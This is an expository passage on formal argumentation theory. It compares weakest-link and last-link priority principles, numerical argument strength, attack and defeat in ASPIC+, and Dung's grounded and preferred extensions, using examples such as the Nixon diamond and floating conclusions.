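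On the descriptive reading, a priority indicates how desirable it is to apply a rule, so the reasoner compares whole sets of rules. Applying the rules of priority 1 and 3 is better than applying those of priority 1 and 2, so the reasoner concludes that the person likes whisky, as under the last-link principle. The priority of a norm usually reflects its authority, and a statute does not lose authority because the facts were hard to establish. But the priority of an empirical generalisation usually reflects its reliability, and its conclusion becomes less reliable when there is doubt about whether the generalisation applies.

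Pardo and colleagues test the claim about norms with a case where a norm depends on a doubtful fact. A zombie has slapped Rob, and anyone a zombie slaps is presumably infected (priority 1). One ought to lock up an infected person (priority 1). One ought not to kill Rob (priority 2), but one ought to kill an infected person (priority 3). Under last link, one ought to kill Rob, since 3 is higher than 2. Under weakest link, one ought to lock him up and not kill him, which Pardo and colleagues find more intuitive.

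They suppose that the rule about slaps guarantees only a 10% chance of infection. A defender of last link could fairly reply that such a rule is no reason to believe that Rob is infected, so the argument for killing him fails before any norm is applied. But last link still has a problem if 60% of slaps cause infection. The agent could then reasonably presume that Rob is infected, yet few people would think that it ought to kill him.

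A small change to the example creates a problem for weakest link too. Suppose the norm for locking up infected people has priority 3, and a norm of priority 2 forbids locking Rob up. Weakest link now rules out both locking him up and killing him, while last link requires both. Most people would want to lock Rob up until they knew more, but would not want to kill him, because he would lose a few days if they locked him up by mistake and his life if they killed him by mistake. Neither principle takes account of how much harm a mistake would do.

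In some systems the claim about norms makes little difference. Pardo and colleagues point out that if only facts, not other norms, can trigger a norm, every argument about what one ought to do has a single normative step. The principles then give the same result, as long as the facts are not in doubt. The designer of a system that contains only norms may use weakest link if it seems to fit them better.

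Weakest link has problems with beliefs as well. Suppose that a stranger's accent suggests that they are Scottish (priority 1). A large survey found that most Scots like whisky (priority 3), while a small one found that most do not (priority 2). The arguments for and against the stranger liking whisky both start with the accent, so both have a weakest link of 1, and weakest link ranks them equally. But the accent is no reason to favour either survey, and the large one is better evidence. Last link correctly favours the argument that the stranger likes whisky.

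Pardo and colleagues describe a repair by Young and colleagues called disjoint weakest link. It ignores the rules that the two arguments share and compares the weakest remaining rule in each, so the large survey wins by 3 to 2. However, *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) notes that an argument's strength may then depend on which argument it attacks. The accent argument has strength 3 against the small survey, but would have strength 1 against an unrelated argument that the stranger dislikes whisky. Under the three layers, an agent was supposed to settle how strong each argument is before looking for conflicts, which it could no longer do.

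Another objection comes from Phan Minh Dung, whose theory of conflicts between arguments underlies ASPIC+. Suppose that the fitness lover who was born in Scotland produces a document that proves they are Scottish. The agent already believed this, but it is now a fact and no longer depends on the rule of priority 1, so the argument that they like whisky uses only the rule of priority 3. Under weakest link, the agent therefore switches from concluding that the person dislikes whisky to concluding that they like it. This violates Dung's principle of credulous cumulativity, which requires the agent to keep its other conclusions when an accepted conclusion becomes a fact.

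For beliefs, the switch seems right. Learning for certain what one had only presumed is new information, and it should be able to make an argument defeat a competing one. But an agent that uses weakest link must remember which of its beliefs it inferred. If it forgets that it inferred the person's nationality from their birthplace, and comes to treat the nationality as a basic belief, it will change its mind about whisky without learning anything. Under last link, its answer about whisky would stay the same.

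Pairing last link with norms and weakest link with beliefs is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but it follows from what priorities usually measure, not from the difference between norms and beliefs as such. To decide whether a snoring professor may stay in the library, one should ask how doubtful it is that snoring counts as misbehaviour. If the university's regulations list snoring by name, that rule should not be ranked weakest in the example, but if a porter made the rule up, weakest link looks more attractive.

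### Numerical strengths

Priorities show which rule is stronger but not by how much. Spaans (2021), in *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation*, gives every premise and rule a weight from 0 to 1. Axioms and strict rules have weight 1, and ordinary premises and defeasible rules have less. For example, the step from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety is an animal" has weight 1, the step to "Tweety can fly" has 0.95, and the step to "Tweety is yellow" has 0.05. The aim is to calculate the strength of the whole argument from these weights, before considering counterarguments.

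The weight of 0.05 shows that these weights do not measure how strong a reason is. Tweety's being a bird is no reason to think that Tweety is yellow. If anything, it is a reason to think that Tweety is not yellow, since 95% of birds would be some other colour. A believer should not accept such a rule, however few objections come to mind, so a logic of belief that used these weights would need a minimum weight for accepting a rule.

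The obvious ways to combine the weights along a chain are to take the smallest or to multiply them. If an argument starts from a premise that is certain and takes three steps of weight 0.9, its strength is 0.9 by the minimum rule and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 by the product rule. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking, since an argument with a single step of 0.8 from such a premise is weaker than this one by the minimum rule but stronger by the product rule.

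Taking the minimum is the numerical version of weakest link. Pollock adopted it for defeasible arguments in 1995. Pardo and colleagues trace the idea back to the philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1786 that the evidence for the last conclusion of a chain can be "no greater than that of the weakest link". Reid's claim is weaker than Pollock's. Reid set only an upper limit, which both 0.729 and 0.9 satisfy, while Pollock claimed that the conclusion's strength equals that limit. Spaans treats the upper limit and the equality as separate principles, and the product rule satisfies only the upper limit.

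Multiplying makes sense if the weights are probabilities and the steps fail independently. Suppose an argument has three steps, each with a 90% chance of holding. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all three hold is 72.9%. If they always fail together, it is 90%, which is the minimum rule's answer. If no two ever fail together, it is 70%, the lowest possible value, because the three 10% chances of failure add up to 30%.

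The minimum rule therefore gives the highest strength consistent with the probabilities. That is roughly right if all three steps depend on the honesty of one clerk, but much too high if they depend on three unrelated sources. When the steps are independent, the error grows with the length of the chain. The product rule gives a probability of about 0.48 that seven steps of 0.9 all hold, while the minimum rule still gives 0.9 after a hundred steps.

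These figures give the probability that the argument succeeds, but its conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Harry could be British for another reason even if the register is wrong about his birthplace. The product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, if the independence assumption is correct. An agent that takes 0.729 as its degree of confidence that Harry is British assumes that he could not be British in any other way.

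The minimum rule needs only the order of the weights, which is an advantage that does not depend on probability. Replacing 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with 3, 2 and 1 would leave every comparison between arguments unchanged, whereas multiplication needs the exact values. Few people could say whether the rule that witnesses usually tell the truth deserves 0.8 or 0.9, but many could say that it is more reliable than the rule that people with red hair have a temper.

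The product rule can also count the same doubt more than once. Spaans holds that each use of a premise or rule should affect the strength of an argument, so a premise that appears twice counts twice. Suppose an argument uses the parish register to show where Harry was born, uses it again to show when, and combines the two conclusions. If the premise that the register is genuine has weight 0.9, the product rule multiplies the argument's strength by 0.81. But there is only one register, and if it is a forgery, both parts of the argument fail together. The minimum rule gets this case right without correction.

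Spaans proposes thirteen principles for judging such methods. Some are so weak that both rules satisfy them. For example, an argument that consists of a single premise must have exactly the weight of that premise, a strict argument from axioms must have strength 1, and an argument must have strength above 0 if all its parts do. Principles of this sort exclude strange methods, but the choice between the minimum and the product depends on how the steps of a particular argument are connected, which the weights do not show.

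Both rules go wrong when a premise is relevant to a later step. Suppose it is certain that Tweety is a penguin. All penguins are birds, which is a strict step with weight 1, and birds presumably fly, with weight 0.95. Both rules give 0.95 for the conclusion that Tweety flies, but the true probability is close to 0. The weight of 0.95 is correct for birds in general, but Tweety is an exception because it is a penguin. The agent can't find this mistake by combining the weights in the chain differently. It has to consider another argument, that Tweety can't fly because it is a penguin.

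## How arguments attack and defeat each other

The argument that Tweety flies because it is a bird contradicts the argument that Tweety does not fly because it is a penguin, although the premises of both are true. To choose between such arguments, an agent has to know where they conflict (attack) and whether one is strong enough to prevail (defeat).

### Premises, conclusions and steps

Undermining attacks an argument's premise, rebuttal attacks its conclusion, and undercutting attacks an inference step. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, illustrates all three by continuing the story of John in Holland Park. A speaker starts from the premise that John was in the park, but a witness, Jan, reports meeting him in Amsterdam. Since witnesses usually tell the truth, Jan's report supports an argument that John was not in the park, which undermines the speaker's premise.

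The speaker replies that they went jogging in the park and saw John there. John's presence in the park is now the conclusion of a defeasible step from what the speaker saw, so Jan's report rebuts it instead of undermining it. Finally, the speaker learns that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend, which gives Jan a reason to lie. This undercuts Jan's argument because it blocks the step from Jan's report to the conclusion that John was in Amsterdam, without showing that the conclusion is false.

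Pollock drew the distinction between rebuttal and undercutting in work published in 1974 and 1987. In his best-known example, an object looks red, so it is presumably red. You then learn that a red light is shining on it. A white object would also look red under that light, so the object's appearance is no longer a reason to think that it is red. But you have no reason to think that it isn't red, since a red object would look red too. If the person who painted the object told you that it was white, that would be a rebuttal, because it would give you a reason to think that the object isn't red. The news that Harry's parents were aliens is an undercut, since it removes the reason for thinking that he is British without showing that he isn't.

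A logic needs sentences about its own rules to express undercuts. In ASPIC+, the user can name a defeasible rule with a sentence meaning that the rule applies. An argument undercuts a step if it concludes that the step's rule does not apply. The user can protect a rule from undercutting by leaving it unnamed.

Some logicians would prefer to allow only undermining. They make every step strict and add the premise that things are normal, so that someone who doubts the step can attack the premise. Prakken reports the objection that a strict step can be reversed. Suppose that men usually have no beard. The strict version is that a man has no beard if things are normal with respect to men and beards. It follows that someone with a beard is not a man if things are normal in that respect, which is odd, since nearly everyone with a beard is a man. Ranking the premises can make such reversed arguments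 lose, but then one must justify the ranking. With a defeasible rule, the reversed argument never arises.

ASPIC+ limits attacks to parts of an argument that could be wrong, so axioms and strict steps cannot be attacked. An argument also attacks only through its final conclusion. Suppose someone extends the penguin argument from "Tweety does not fly" to "presumably, Tweety has no wings." According to *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, the extended argument does not attack the bird argument, because having no wings does not conflict with anything in it. The subargument ending in "Tweety does not fly" makes the attack. If the extended argument also counted as an attacker, so would every other continuation of the penguin argument, and there would be infinitely many if all of classical logic were available.

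### From attack to defeat

An argument depends on all its subarguments, so an attack on one of them is also an attack on the whole. For example, someone might argue from a parish register that Harry was born in Bermuda, and from his birthplace that he is British. An argument from a midwife's letter that he was not born in Bermuda attacks the subargument about his birthplace directly and the whole argument indirectly, although the letter is no reason to think that he isn't British.

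Only the subargument attacks the letter argument in return. Its conclusion, that Harry was born in Bermuda, contradicts the letter argument's conclusion, but the conclusion that he is British is compatible with it. Undercuts are also usually one-way. For example, nothing in the argument from the object's red appearance contradicts the claim that there is a red light.

An attack counts as a defeat unless the attacked subargument is stronger than the attacker. So if two arguments of equal strength rebut each other, each defeats the other. The strengths may come from the weakest-link or last-link principle, or from any other ranking the user supplies.

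We should compare an attacker with the subargument it attacks, not with the whole argument. Suppose the register is badly smudged, so that the rule from the register to Harry's birthplace has priority 1, while the rule from the letter has priority 2 and the rule from birthplace to nationality has priority 3. Under last link, the argument that Harry is British has strength 3, but its subargument about his birthplace has only strength 1. If we compared the letter argument with the whole argument, its attack on the whole would fail, but it would still defeat the subargument. The agent would then believe that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda, while also believing that he wasn't born there. In ASPIC+ the letter argument defeats both, because the conflict is over the birthplace, where the letter argument has strength 2 and the register argument has strength 1.

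A failed attack still shows that two arguments contain incompatible information. Modgil and Prakken therefore argue in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that an agent should never accept two arguments if one attacks the other, even if the attack fails. Most earlier systems required only that no accepted argument defeat another. Modgil and Prakken's later chapter mentions certain conditions under which the two requirements lead to the same result.

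Strength always matters for rebuttals, because the agent has to weigh reasons for and against the same conclusion. In Tweety's case, the usual principle is that information about a narrower class takes priority, so the penguin argument defeats the bird argument.

Strength normally matters for undermining too, except when an agent assumes a premise only for lack of evidence against it. Suppose a traveller finds no noon train in the timetable and assumes that there isn't one. If the traveller then has any argument, however weak, that there is a noon train, the assumption fails, because it depended on there being no such argument.

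### Can an undercut be too weak?

In ASPIC+, an undercut always succeeds, whatever the relative strength of the two arguments. Modgil and Prakken's reason is that an undercut is itself an argument for preferring not to draw a conclusion. For example, the argument that an object is under a red light implies that an agent should not infer the object's colour from how it looks. A ranking that let the agent make the inference anyway would contradict this preference. The agent can still attack the undercut, for instance by arguing that the bulb is white, and whether that attack succeeds does depend on strength.

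They also point out that undercuts can often replace rankings. Instead of ranking the penguin argument above the bird argument, an agent could argue that Tweety is a penguin, so the rule about birds does not apply to it. This makes the reason for the preference explicit. But a ranking cannot replace every undercut. In Pollock's example there is only one argument about the object's colour, so there is no opposing argument to rank above it.

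This explains well what an undercut does, but not how strong an undercut has to be. Suppose you see a red object in what looks like ordinary daylight, and a stranger who enjoys practical jokes tells you that the light is red. If you accept the rule that people usually tell the truth, you have an undercut. It defeats the argument from your eyesight unless you think of an objection, such as the stranger's fondness for jokes. The stranger's remark is only a weak reason for not drawing the conclusion that the object is red, and it is not clear why such a reason should always prevail when a weak reason against the conclusion need not.

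In their 2020 paper, Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel also make an undercut's success depend on its strength. They use Pollock's example, but suppose that the agent believes there is no red light in the room. Someone then asks the agent to consider that there might be one. In Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic an argument can start from any sentence, so the agent is now aware of an argument that starts from the red light and concludes that the rule about appearances fails. If undercuts always succeeded, this one would defeat the argument that the object is red, even though the agent believes there is no red light. They therefore require an undercut to be at least as strong as the subargument it attacks. The undercut from the red light fails because its disbelieved premise and defeasible step give it rank 6, the weakest, while the argument from the object's appearance has rank 2.

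This case is not much of a problem for Modgil and Prakken. In ASPIC+, arguments start only from the knowledge base, and a careful user would not include the premise that there is a red light if the agent believes there is none. Even in the 2020 logic, the comparison is not always needed. If the agent is aware of the one-line argument that there is no red light, that argument undermines the undercut and defeats it. The comparison makes a difference when the agent believes only implicitly that there is no red light.

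The 2020 rule also does not solve the problem of the joking stranger. The attacked subargument always ends in a defeasible step, so its rank is 2 at best. An undercut whose premises the agent believes has rank 1 or 2, so it always succeeds, however weak its rules are. The comparison only stops undercuts whose premises are in a lower class than those of the attacked subargument, including undercuts that start from an open question. If the agent has no view about the lighting, it therefore goes on believing that the object is red. This is sensible for someone who has never checked the bulb and less sensible for someone who knows that half the bulbs in the building are red, but the logic does not distinguish the two.

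In the 2021 paper, Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel have the agent disregard arguments with premises it does not believe, so the argument from the absent light is no longer a threat. They also let undercuts succeed regardless of strength, as in ASPIC+.

### Rebutting the conclusion of a strict step

Logicians also disagree about which conclusions an argument can rebut. Suppose the register is a reason to think Harry was born in Bermuda, which strictly implies that he was not born in Europe. His accent is a reason to think he was born in Europe. Under restricted rebuttal, an argument can rebut only the conclusion of a defeasible step. The register argument therefore attacks the accent argument, but not vice versa, because the conclusion that Harry was not born in Europe comes from a strict step. Under unrestricted rebuttal, an argument can rebut any conclusion that depends on at least one defeasible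 step, so the two arguments attack each other.

ASPIC+ uses restricted rebuttal. Modgil and Prakken argue that anyone who rejects the conclusion of a strict step has to reject something that came before it, and should attack that instead. Here the opponent can add a strict step to the accent argument, concluding that Harry was not born in Bermuda because he was presumably born in Europe. This rebuts the disputed claim in the register argument, that Harry was born in Bermuda. Modgil and Prakken recommend including the reversed form of every strict rule so that such steps are always available. They add that allowing attacks on strict conclusions can lead to inconsistent beliefs under some systems for evaluating arguments.

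Caminada, Modgil and Oren, in *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut*, argue that this detour can force speakers to claim more than they know. In their example, John says Bob will attend two conferences this year because both accepted his papers. Mary replies that this is impossible because Bob's £1,000 budget covers only one foreign trip.

John has a defeasible argument for each conference and combines them in a strict step to conclude that Bob will attend both. Under restricted rebuttal, Mary cannot attack that conclusion. She has to say either that Bob will attend the first conference and so not the second, or that he will attend the second and so not the first, but she has no idea which one he will attend. Under unrestricted rebuttal, she can say that he won't attend both.

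Caminada and colleagues accept that the problem mainly concerns dialogue. If a single reasoner constructs all the arguments from a fixed set of premises and rules, constructing an argument commits nobody to anything, and restricted rebuttal seems acceptable. But this defence assumes that the reasoner constructs all the arguments. Suppose an agent knows John's argument and Mary's short reply, which are equally strong, but has not constructed the two longer arguments. Under restricted rebuttal, John's argument defeats Mary's and nothing attacks John's, so the agent concludes that Bob will attend both conferences, and the budget makes no difference. Under unrestricted rebuttal, the two arguments defeat each other. An agent that has not constructed all the arguments therefore has a reason to use unrestricted rebuttal even if it never talks to anybody.

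Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel choose unrestricted rebuttal for this sort of reason, and in the 2020 paper they also allow arguments to rebut conclusions that depend on no defeasible step. Suppose an agent has no idea where Harry was born and is aware of two strict arguments. One is that he was born in Hamilton, so he was born in Bermuda. The other is that he was born in Lisbon, so he was not born in Bermuda. Neither has a defeasible step, so neither rebuts the other even under ordinary unrestricted rebuttal. If the agent has no other arguments, it would accept both and believe a contradiction. Once rebuttals can target strict arguments, the two defeat each other. The 2021 logic doesn't need this provision, because the agent doesn't believe the arguments' premises and so disregards both.

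Prakken has proposed a middle course that Modgil and Prakken call weak rebuttal. A strict step from a single doubtful conclusion adds no doubt, but a strict step from several combines their doubts. Prakken's example is a lottery with a million tickets and one prize, where it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will. Weak rebuttal therefore allows an attack on a strict conclusion only if the step combines at least two fallible subarguments. Mary can deny that Bob will attend both conferences, but the accent argument still has to attack the register argument at its claim about the birthplace. This fits both examples better than either of the original rules. But it doesn't help an agent that has never thought of the detour, because the accent argument alone still has no effect on the register argument.

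Earlier systems also differed in the form of rebuttal they used. Pollock's reasoning program OSCAR used a form of unrestricted rebuttal in one version and a restricted form in the 1995 version. Prakken used a form of unrestricted rebuttal in a system he developed with Giovanni Sartor in 1997, before adopting the restricted form in ASPIC+.

### Defeat in the 2021 logic

The definition of defeat that Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel give in 2021 uses only undercuts and unrestricted rebuttals. Suppose that the agent is aware of two arguments A and B, believes all their premises, and accepts their defeasible rules, and that their strict steps are valid. Then A defeats B if at least one of these conditions holds:

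- A concludes that the last rule of some subargument of B, which must be a defeasible rule, does not apply.
- B is defeasible, A's conclusion contradicts the conclusion of some subargument of B, and A is at least as strong as that subargument.

An argument A is at least as strong as a subargument if A is strict or the subargument is defeasible. Two conclusions contradict each other if each deductively implies the negation of the other, so "Harry is British" contradicts "Harry is Portuguese and not British". In the 2020 paper, two conclusions contradicted each other only if one was exactly the other with a "not" added or removed.

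The definition has no separate condition for undermining, because undermining cannot succeed when the agent believes all the premises. If a strict argument concluded that a premise of B was false, the agent's basic beliefs would contradict each other, which the model rules out. A defeasible argument would be too weak to defeat the premise, because a premise alone counts as a strict argument.

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel use an example about a survey to show that undermining can succeed in the 2020 logic. A researcher considers an argument from some data to a claim. She thinks that one of the measuring devices may be defective because of earlier problems with it, and if it is, the data are false. She is undecided about both the defect and the data. The argument that the device is defective and so the data are false is strict, and so is the premise about the data taken alone. Both have rank 3,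 so the attack succeeds and she does not come to believe the claim. The 2021 agent gets the same result more directly, by disregarding an argument from data that it does not believe.

The comparison of strength in the second condition has four cases.

| A | The contradicted subargument of B | Does the rebuttal succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| strict | strict | the case cannot arise |
| strict | defeasible | yes |
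| defeasible | defeasible | yes |
| defeasible | strict | no |

If an attacking argument and the subargument it contradicts are both strict, the agent's beliefs would have to be inconsistent, as in the argument about undermining. The comparison therefore prevents a defeat only when a defeasible argument contradicts a strict subargument. Suppose someone argues that the register records the births of Harry and his sister, so it records at least two births, so the parish presumably kept careful records. Someone else objects that the parish was very poor, so its register presumably records fewer than two births. The objection fails because it is defeasible and contradicts the strict part of the argument.

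Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel also define a restricted version of rebuttal that drops the comparison. The attacked subargument must end in a defeasible step, so it is always defeasible and the attack always succeeds.

In both versions, two defeasible arguments with contradictory final conclusions defeat each other if each ends in a defeasible step. In the unrestricted version, they defeat each other whatever kind of step they end in. Suppose an agent accepts the silly rule that people who drink coffee are presumably not British, and sees Harry drinking coffee. The resulting argument that Harry is not British and the argument from the parish register defeat each other. The same is true of the bird and penguin arguments, and of the arguments from the large and small surveys about whisky, because the 2021 ranking treats all defeasible arguments alike.

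The agent can make up for this with undercuts. If it accepts the rule that penguins are exceptions to the generalisation about birds, it can argue that the generalisation does not apply to Tweety. This undercut defeats the bird argument, which cannot attack it in return. Likewise, the agent can argue that the rule based on the small survey does not apply because there is a larger one. But it needs a separate rule for each such conflict, and it must have considered the undercut. An agent that knows large surveys are more reliable, but has never used this to argue against the small one, will treat the two surveys as equals.

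## How conflicts between arguments are resolved

An agent that knows which arguments defeat which still has to decide which ones to accept. A defeat need not be final, because a further argument may defeat the defeating argument. Suppose an agent has three arguments about Harry.

- The birthplace argument: Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably British.
- The parents argument: a record lists Harry's parents as aliens, so they presumably were, so the rule about Bermuda does not apply to him.
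- The archivist's argument: the record comes from a batch that is full of errors, so it is not a reliable guide to who his parents were.

The archivist's argument undercuts the parents argument, which undercuts the birthplace argument. Nothing defeats the archivist's argument, so the agent should accept it and reject the parents argument. The parents argument was the only objection to the birthplace argument, which the agent can now accept again. Logicians call this reinstatement.

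The agent's rule so far is to accept an argument if it rejects everything that defeats the argument, and to reject an argument if it accepts something that defeats it. Prakken points out two situations in which this rule is not enough. If two arguments defeat each other, the rule lets the agent accept either one and reject the other. If an argument defeats itself, the agent can neither accept nor reject it without breaking the rule. Prakken's example of self-defeat is about Hendrik, a monk in a country where everyone either always lies or always tells the truth. Monks tend to be truthful, so Hendrik presumably is. But Hendrik says that he is a liar, so he is not truthful, which contradicts an earlier step of the same argument.

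### Dung's definitions

The standard way of dealing with such cases comes from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung proposes that a rational agent believes a statement if it can defend an argument for the statement against all counterarguments. He defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation, called "attack", that specifies which arguments defeat which. The framework leaves out the premises, steps and strengths of the arguments, since these have already determined the defeats. Dung then defines several kinds of sets of arguments that an agent might accept.

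- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it defeats itself or another argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if, whenever something defeats that argument, some member of the set defeats the attacker in turn.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A set is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.
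- A set is preferred if it is admissible and is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A set is stable if it is conflict-free and defeats every argument outside it.

The three arguments about Harry form eight possible sets, including the empty one.

| Set | Conflict-free? | Admissible? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | yes | yes | no, since it defends the archivist's argument |
| Archivist's | yes | yes | no, since it defends the birthplace argument |
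| Parents | yes | no, since it has no reply to the archivist | no |
| Birthplace | yes | no, since it has no reply to the parents argument | no |
| Archivist's and birthplace | yes | yes | yes |
| The other three sets | no | no | no |

The only complete set contains the archivist's and birthplace arguments, so it is the grounded extension and the only preferred set. It is also stable, because it defeats the parents argument. Dung proved that the grounded, preferred and stable sets always coincide if there is no endless chain of arguments in which each is defeated by the next. Two arguments that defeat each other create such a chain, since it can alternate between them forever.

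### Finding the grounded extension in rounds

Checking every set is impractical for a large framework, since even thirty arguments form more than a billion sets. The agent can find the grounded extension more quickly by accepting arguments in rounds. It starts with the empty set, and in each round it forms the set of all arguments that the previous set defends.

1. The empty set defeats nothing, so it defends only arguments that nothing defeats. The agent accepts the archivist's argument.
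2. The archivist's argument defeats the parents argument, which is the only one that defeats the birthplace argument. The agent now accepts both the archivist's and the birthplace arguments.
3. These two arguments defend themselves and nothing else, so the set stays the same and the agent stops.

In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The rounds are F(∅) = {archivist's}, F({archivist's}) = {archivist's, birthplace}, and F({archivist's, birthplace}) = {archivist's, birthplace}. A set that F leaves unchanged is a fixed point of F, and the grounded extension is the smallest fixed point. If a set defends an argument, so does every set that contains it, so later rounds never remove an argument accepted earlier. Each round before the last adds at least one argument, so thirty arguments need at most thirty-one rounds, including the last one to check that nothing changes.

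With infinitely many arguments, the rounds may never end, but together they still produce the whole grounded extension if each argument has only finitely many defeaters. The extension may also be empty, as in an endless chain where each argument defeats the one before it. Every argument in the chain has a defeater, so the first round accepts nothing.

New arguments can reverse the outcome. Suppose the agent learns that the archivist examined the wrong batch of records, and has no reason to doubt this. The agent now accepts the argument about the wrong batch in the first round and the parents argument in the second. The birthplace argument is no longer in the grounded extension, although its premise is still true and nobody has raised a new objection to it. Argumentation frameworks account for nonmonotonic reasoning by keeping existing arguments available when new information arrives, while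 allowing the agent to stop accepting them.

### The Nixon diamond

Richard Nixon was a Quaker, so he was presumably a pacifist. He was also a Republican, so he was presumably not a pacifist. If the two arguments are equally strong, they defeat each other. Logicians call this example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

There are three complete sets. The empty set is complete because it defends neither argument. The set containing only the Quaker argument is complete because that argument defeats its only defeater, the Republican argument. The set containing only the Republican argument is complete for the same reason. The grounded extension is therefore empty. The two nonempty sets are both preferred and stable, and Nixon is a pacifist only in the one containing the Quaker argument. Accepting arguments in rounds also gives the empty extension. The first round accepts neither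 argument because each has a defeater, and later rounds accept neither because each can be restored only by itself.

A third argument can break a tie between two others. In an example of Dung's, a speaker says that their government cannot negotiate with the listener's because the listener's does not recognise it. The listener replies that the speaker's government does not recognise theirs either, so the two arguments defeat each other. The speaker then says that the listener's government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it. This third argument defeats the listener's and is itself undefeated, so the first round accepts it and the second round restores the speaker's original argument.

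Without such an argument, an agent with two preferred sets needs a policy for forming beliefs. Horty (2002) discusses three in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*. The agent could pick one set arbitrarily, as people often do when they have to act, but then two agents with the same information could believe different things. The agent could instead believe whatever at least one set supports. It would then believe that Nixon was a pacifist and also that he was not, but it would not believe the conjunction, since no set supports it. Finally, the agent could believe only what every set supports, and so have no opinion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

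Prakken thinks the right policy depends on the purpose. A judge should convict only on conclusions that every set supports, but a software agent with two conflicting goals may do better to pick one and achieve it than to achieve neither.

### Why use the grounded extension?

The grounded extension is attractive for defining belief mainly because every framework has exactly one. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel use it to define argument-based belief. Every framework also has at least one preferred set, but it may have many. An agent with twenty unrelated conflicts like the Nixon diamond has 2²⁰ preferred sets, more than a million. A framework may have no stable set, as when its only argument is the one about Hendrik, or when three arguments defeat each other in a circle. An agent that believed whatever every stable set supports would then believe the conclusion of every argument, because no stable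 set would exclude any.

The grounded extension is also cautious. Its members belong to every preferred set, so none of them depends on an arbitrary choice between equally good arguments.

A drawback of this caution is that unresolved conflicts spread. In an example of Prakken's, Dixon is a Quaker, so he is presumably a pacifist, so he presumably has no gun. He is also a Republican, so he is presumably not a pacifist. He lives in Chicago, so he presumably has a gun. Suppose the argument that he has no gun is stronger than the Chicago argument and defeats it. The grounded extension contains neither the argument that he has no gun nor anything that defeats it, so the Chicago argument stays out too. The logicians David Makinson and Karl Schlechta call arguments like the one that Dixon has no gun zombies, because they are neither accepted nor dead and can still block others.

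For Dixon this seems right, since he may well be a pacifist and that is a reason to doubt that he has a gun. But it also lets a bad argument block a good one. In the 2021 logic of Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel, the silly argument about coffee ties with the one from the parish register, so the agent loses its belief that Harry is British, along with everything it inferred from that belief. Preferred sets would not help, since neither argument belongs to all of them. The fault lies in how the logic compares strengths, but under any cautious way of settling ties, such a fault will make the agent lose beliefs it has good reason to hold.

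The grounded extension has another drawback when the agent can't settle a conflict but doesn't need to. Suppose there is no archivist, and the agent has two new arguments about the record of Harry's parents. The ink suggests that the clerk forged the record alone, and the handwriting suggests that the clerk's brother forged it alone. These arguments are equally strong and defeat each other, and each defeats the parents argument. Every argument now has a defeater, so the grounded extension is empty and the agent has no opinion about whether Harry is British. There are two preferred sets, one with the clerk argument and the other with the brother argument, and both include the birthplace argument. The preferred sets give the better answer here because the record is a forgery whichever of the two men forged it.

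### Floating conclusions

In the forgery case, both preferred sets contain the same argument that Harry is British. In other cases, the preferred sets share a conclusion but not the argument for it. In Prakken's example, Brigt Rykkje was born in the Netherlands, so he is presumably Dutch and therefore presumably likes ice skating. He also has a Norwegian name, so he is presumably Norwegian and, again, presumably likes ice skating. Assuming he has only one nationality, the two arguments defeat each other. Each preferred set supports the conclusion that he likes skating, but by a different argument. Logicians call such a conclusion a floating conclusion.

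Sometimes two arguments attack each other but support the same conclusion, and each preferred set contains only one of them. If belief requires an argument that belongs to the grounded extension or to every preferred set, an agent cannot believe the conclusion on the basis of either argument. The agent could still believe it because every preferred set supports it, but that is a fact about the whole framework, which contains no single argument that the agent could give as its reason.

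The agent could try to reason by cases that Rykkje likes skating, since he is either Dutch or Norwegian and presumably likes skating either way. The agent can infer "Dutch or Norwegian" from "Dutch" by a strict step, but the resulting argument still has "Dutch" as a subargument, so whatever defeats the subargument defeats the whole. The agent needs a separate defeasible rule, for instance that a person born in the Netherlands with a Norwegian name is presumably either Dutch or Norwegian. If it also accepts the rule that people of either nationality presumably like skating, it has a single argument that doesn't depend on which nationality he has. Neither of the original arguments contradicts any step of this one, so it belongs to the grounded extension. The agent can therefore have an argument-based belief in the floating conclusion that Rykkje likes skating, provided that it accepts a rule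 by which one of the two conflicting arguments is presumably right.

### Must one of the arguments be right?

Horty argues that a cautious reasoner need not assume this. In his main example, your parents are dying and have half a million dollars each. You want to put a large deposit on a yacht, which you can afford only if you inherit from at least one of them. Your brother writes that your father is leaving his money to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister writes that your mother is leaving her money to her and your father is leaving his to you. Both siblings are extremely reliable, and you can't get any more information. The letters contradict each other, but each implies that you will inherit half a million dollars, so this is a floating conclusion. Horty would not rely on it. At least one sibling must be wrong, so both may be, and you may inherit nothing. Most of the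 people he informally asked were also suspicious.

Horty suggests imagining that you first received only your brother's letter, in which case you could reasonably expect the money. If your sister's letter should then make you less confident, floating conclusions are less secure than conclusions that rest on one undefeated argument, and a reasoner could coherently accept only the latter.

But whether you should become less confident that you will inherit something depends on why your siblings disagree. Each parent will either leave you the money or not, which gives four possibilities. Suppose these were equally likely beforehand, that each sibling is right 95% of the time, and that a mistaken sibling is equally likely to report any of the three wrong possibilities. After your brother's letter, the chance that you will inherit nothing is about 1.7%. If the siblings make mistakes independently,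 your sister's letter reduces it to about 0.9%, because both siblings would have to be wrong for you to inherit nothing, while a single mistake is enough to explain why their letters disagree. Your confidence should fall only if the letters suggest a common source of error, such as your parents telling each child a different story to avoid a quarrel.

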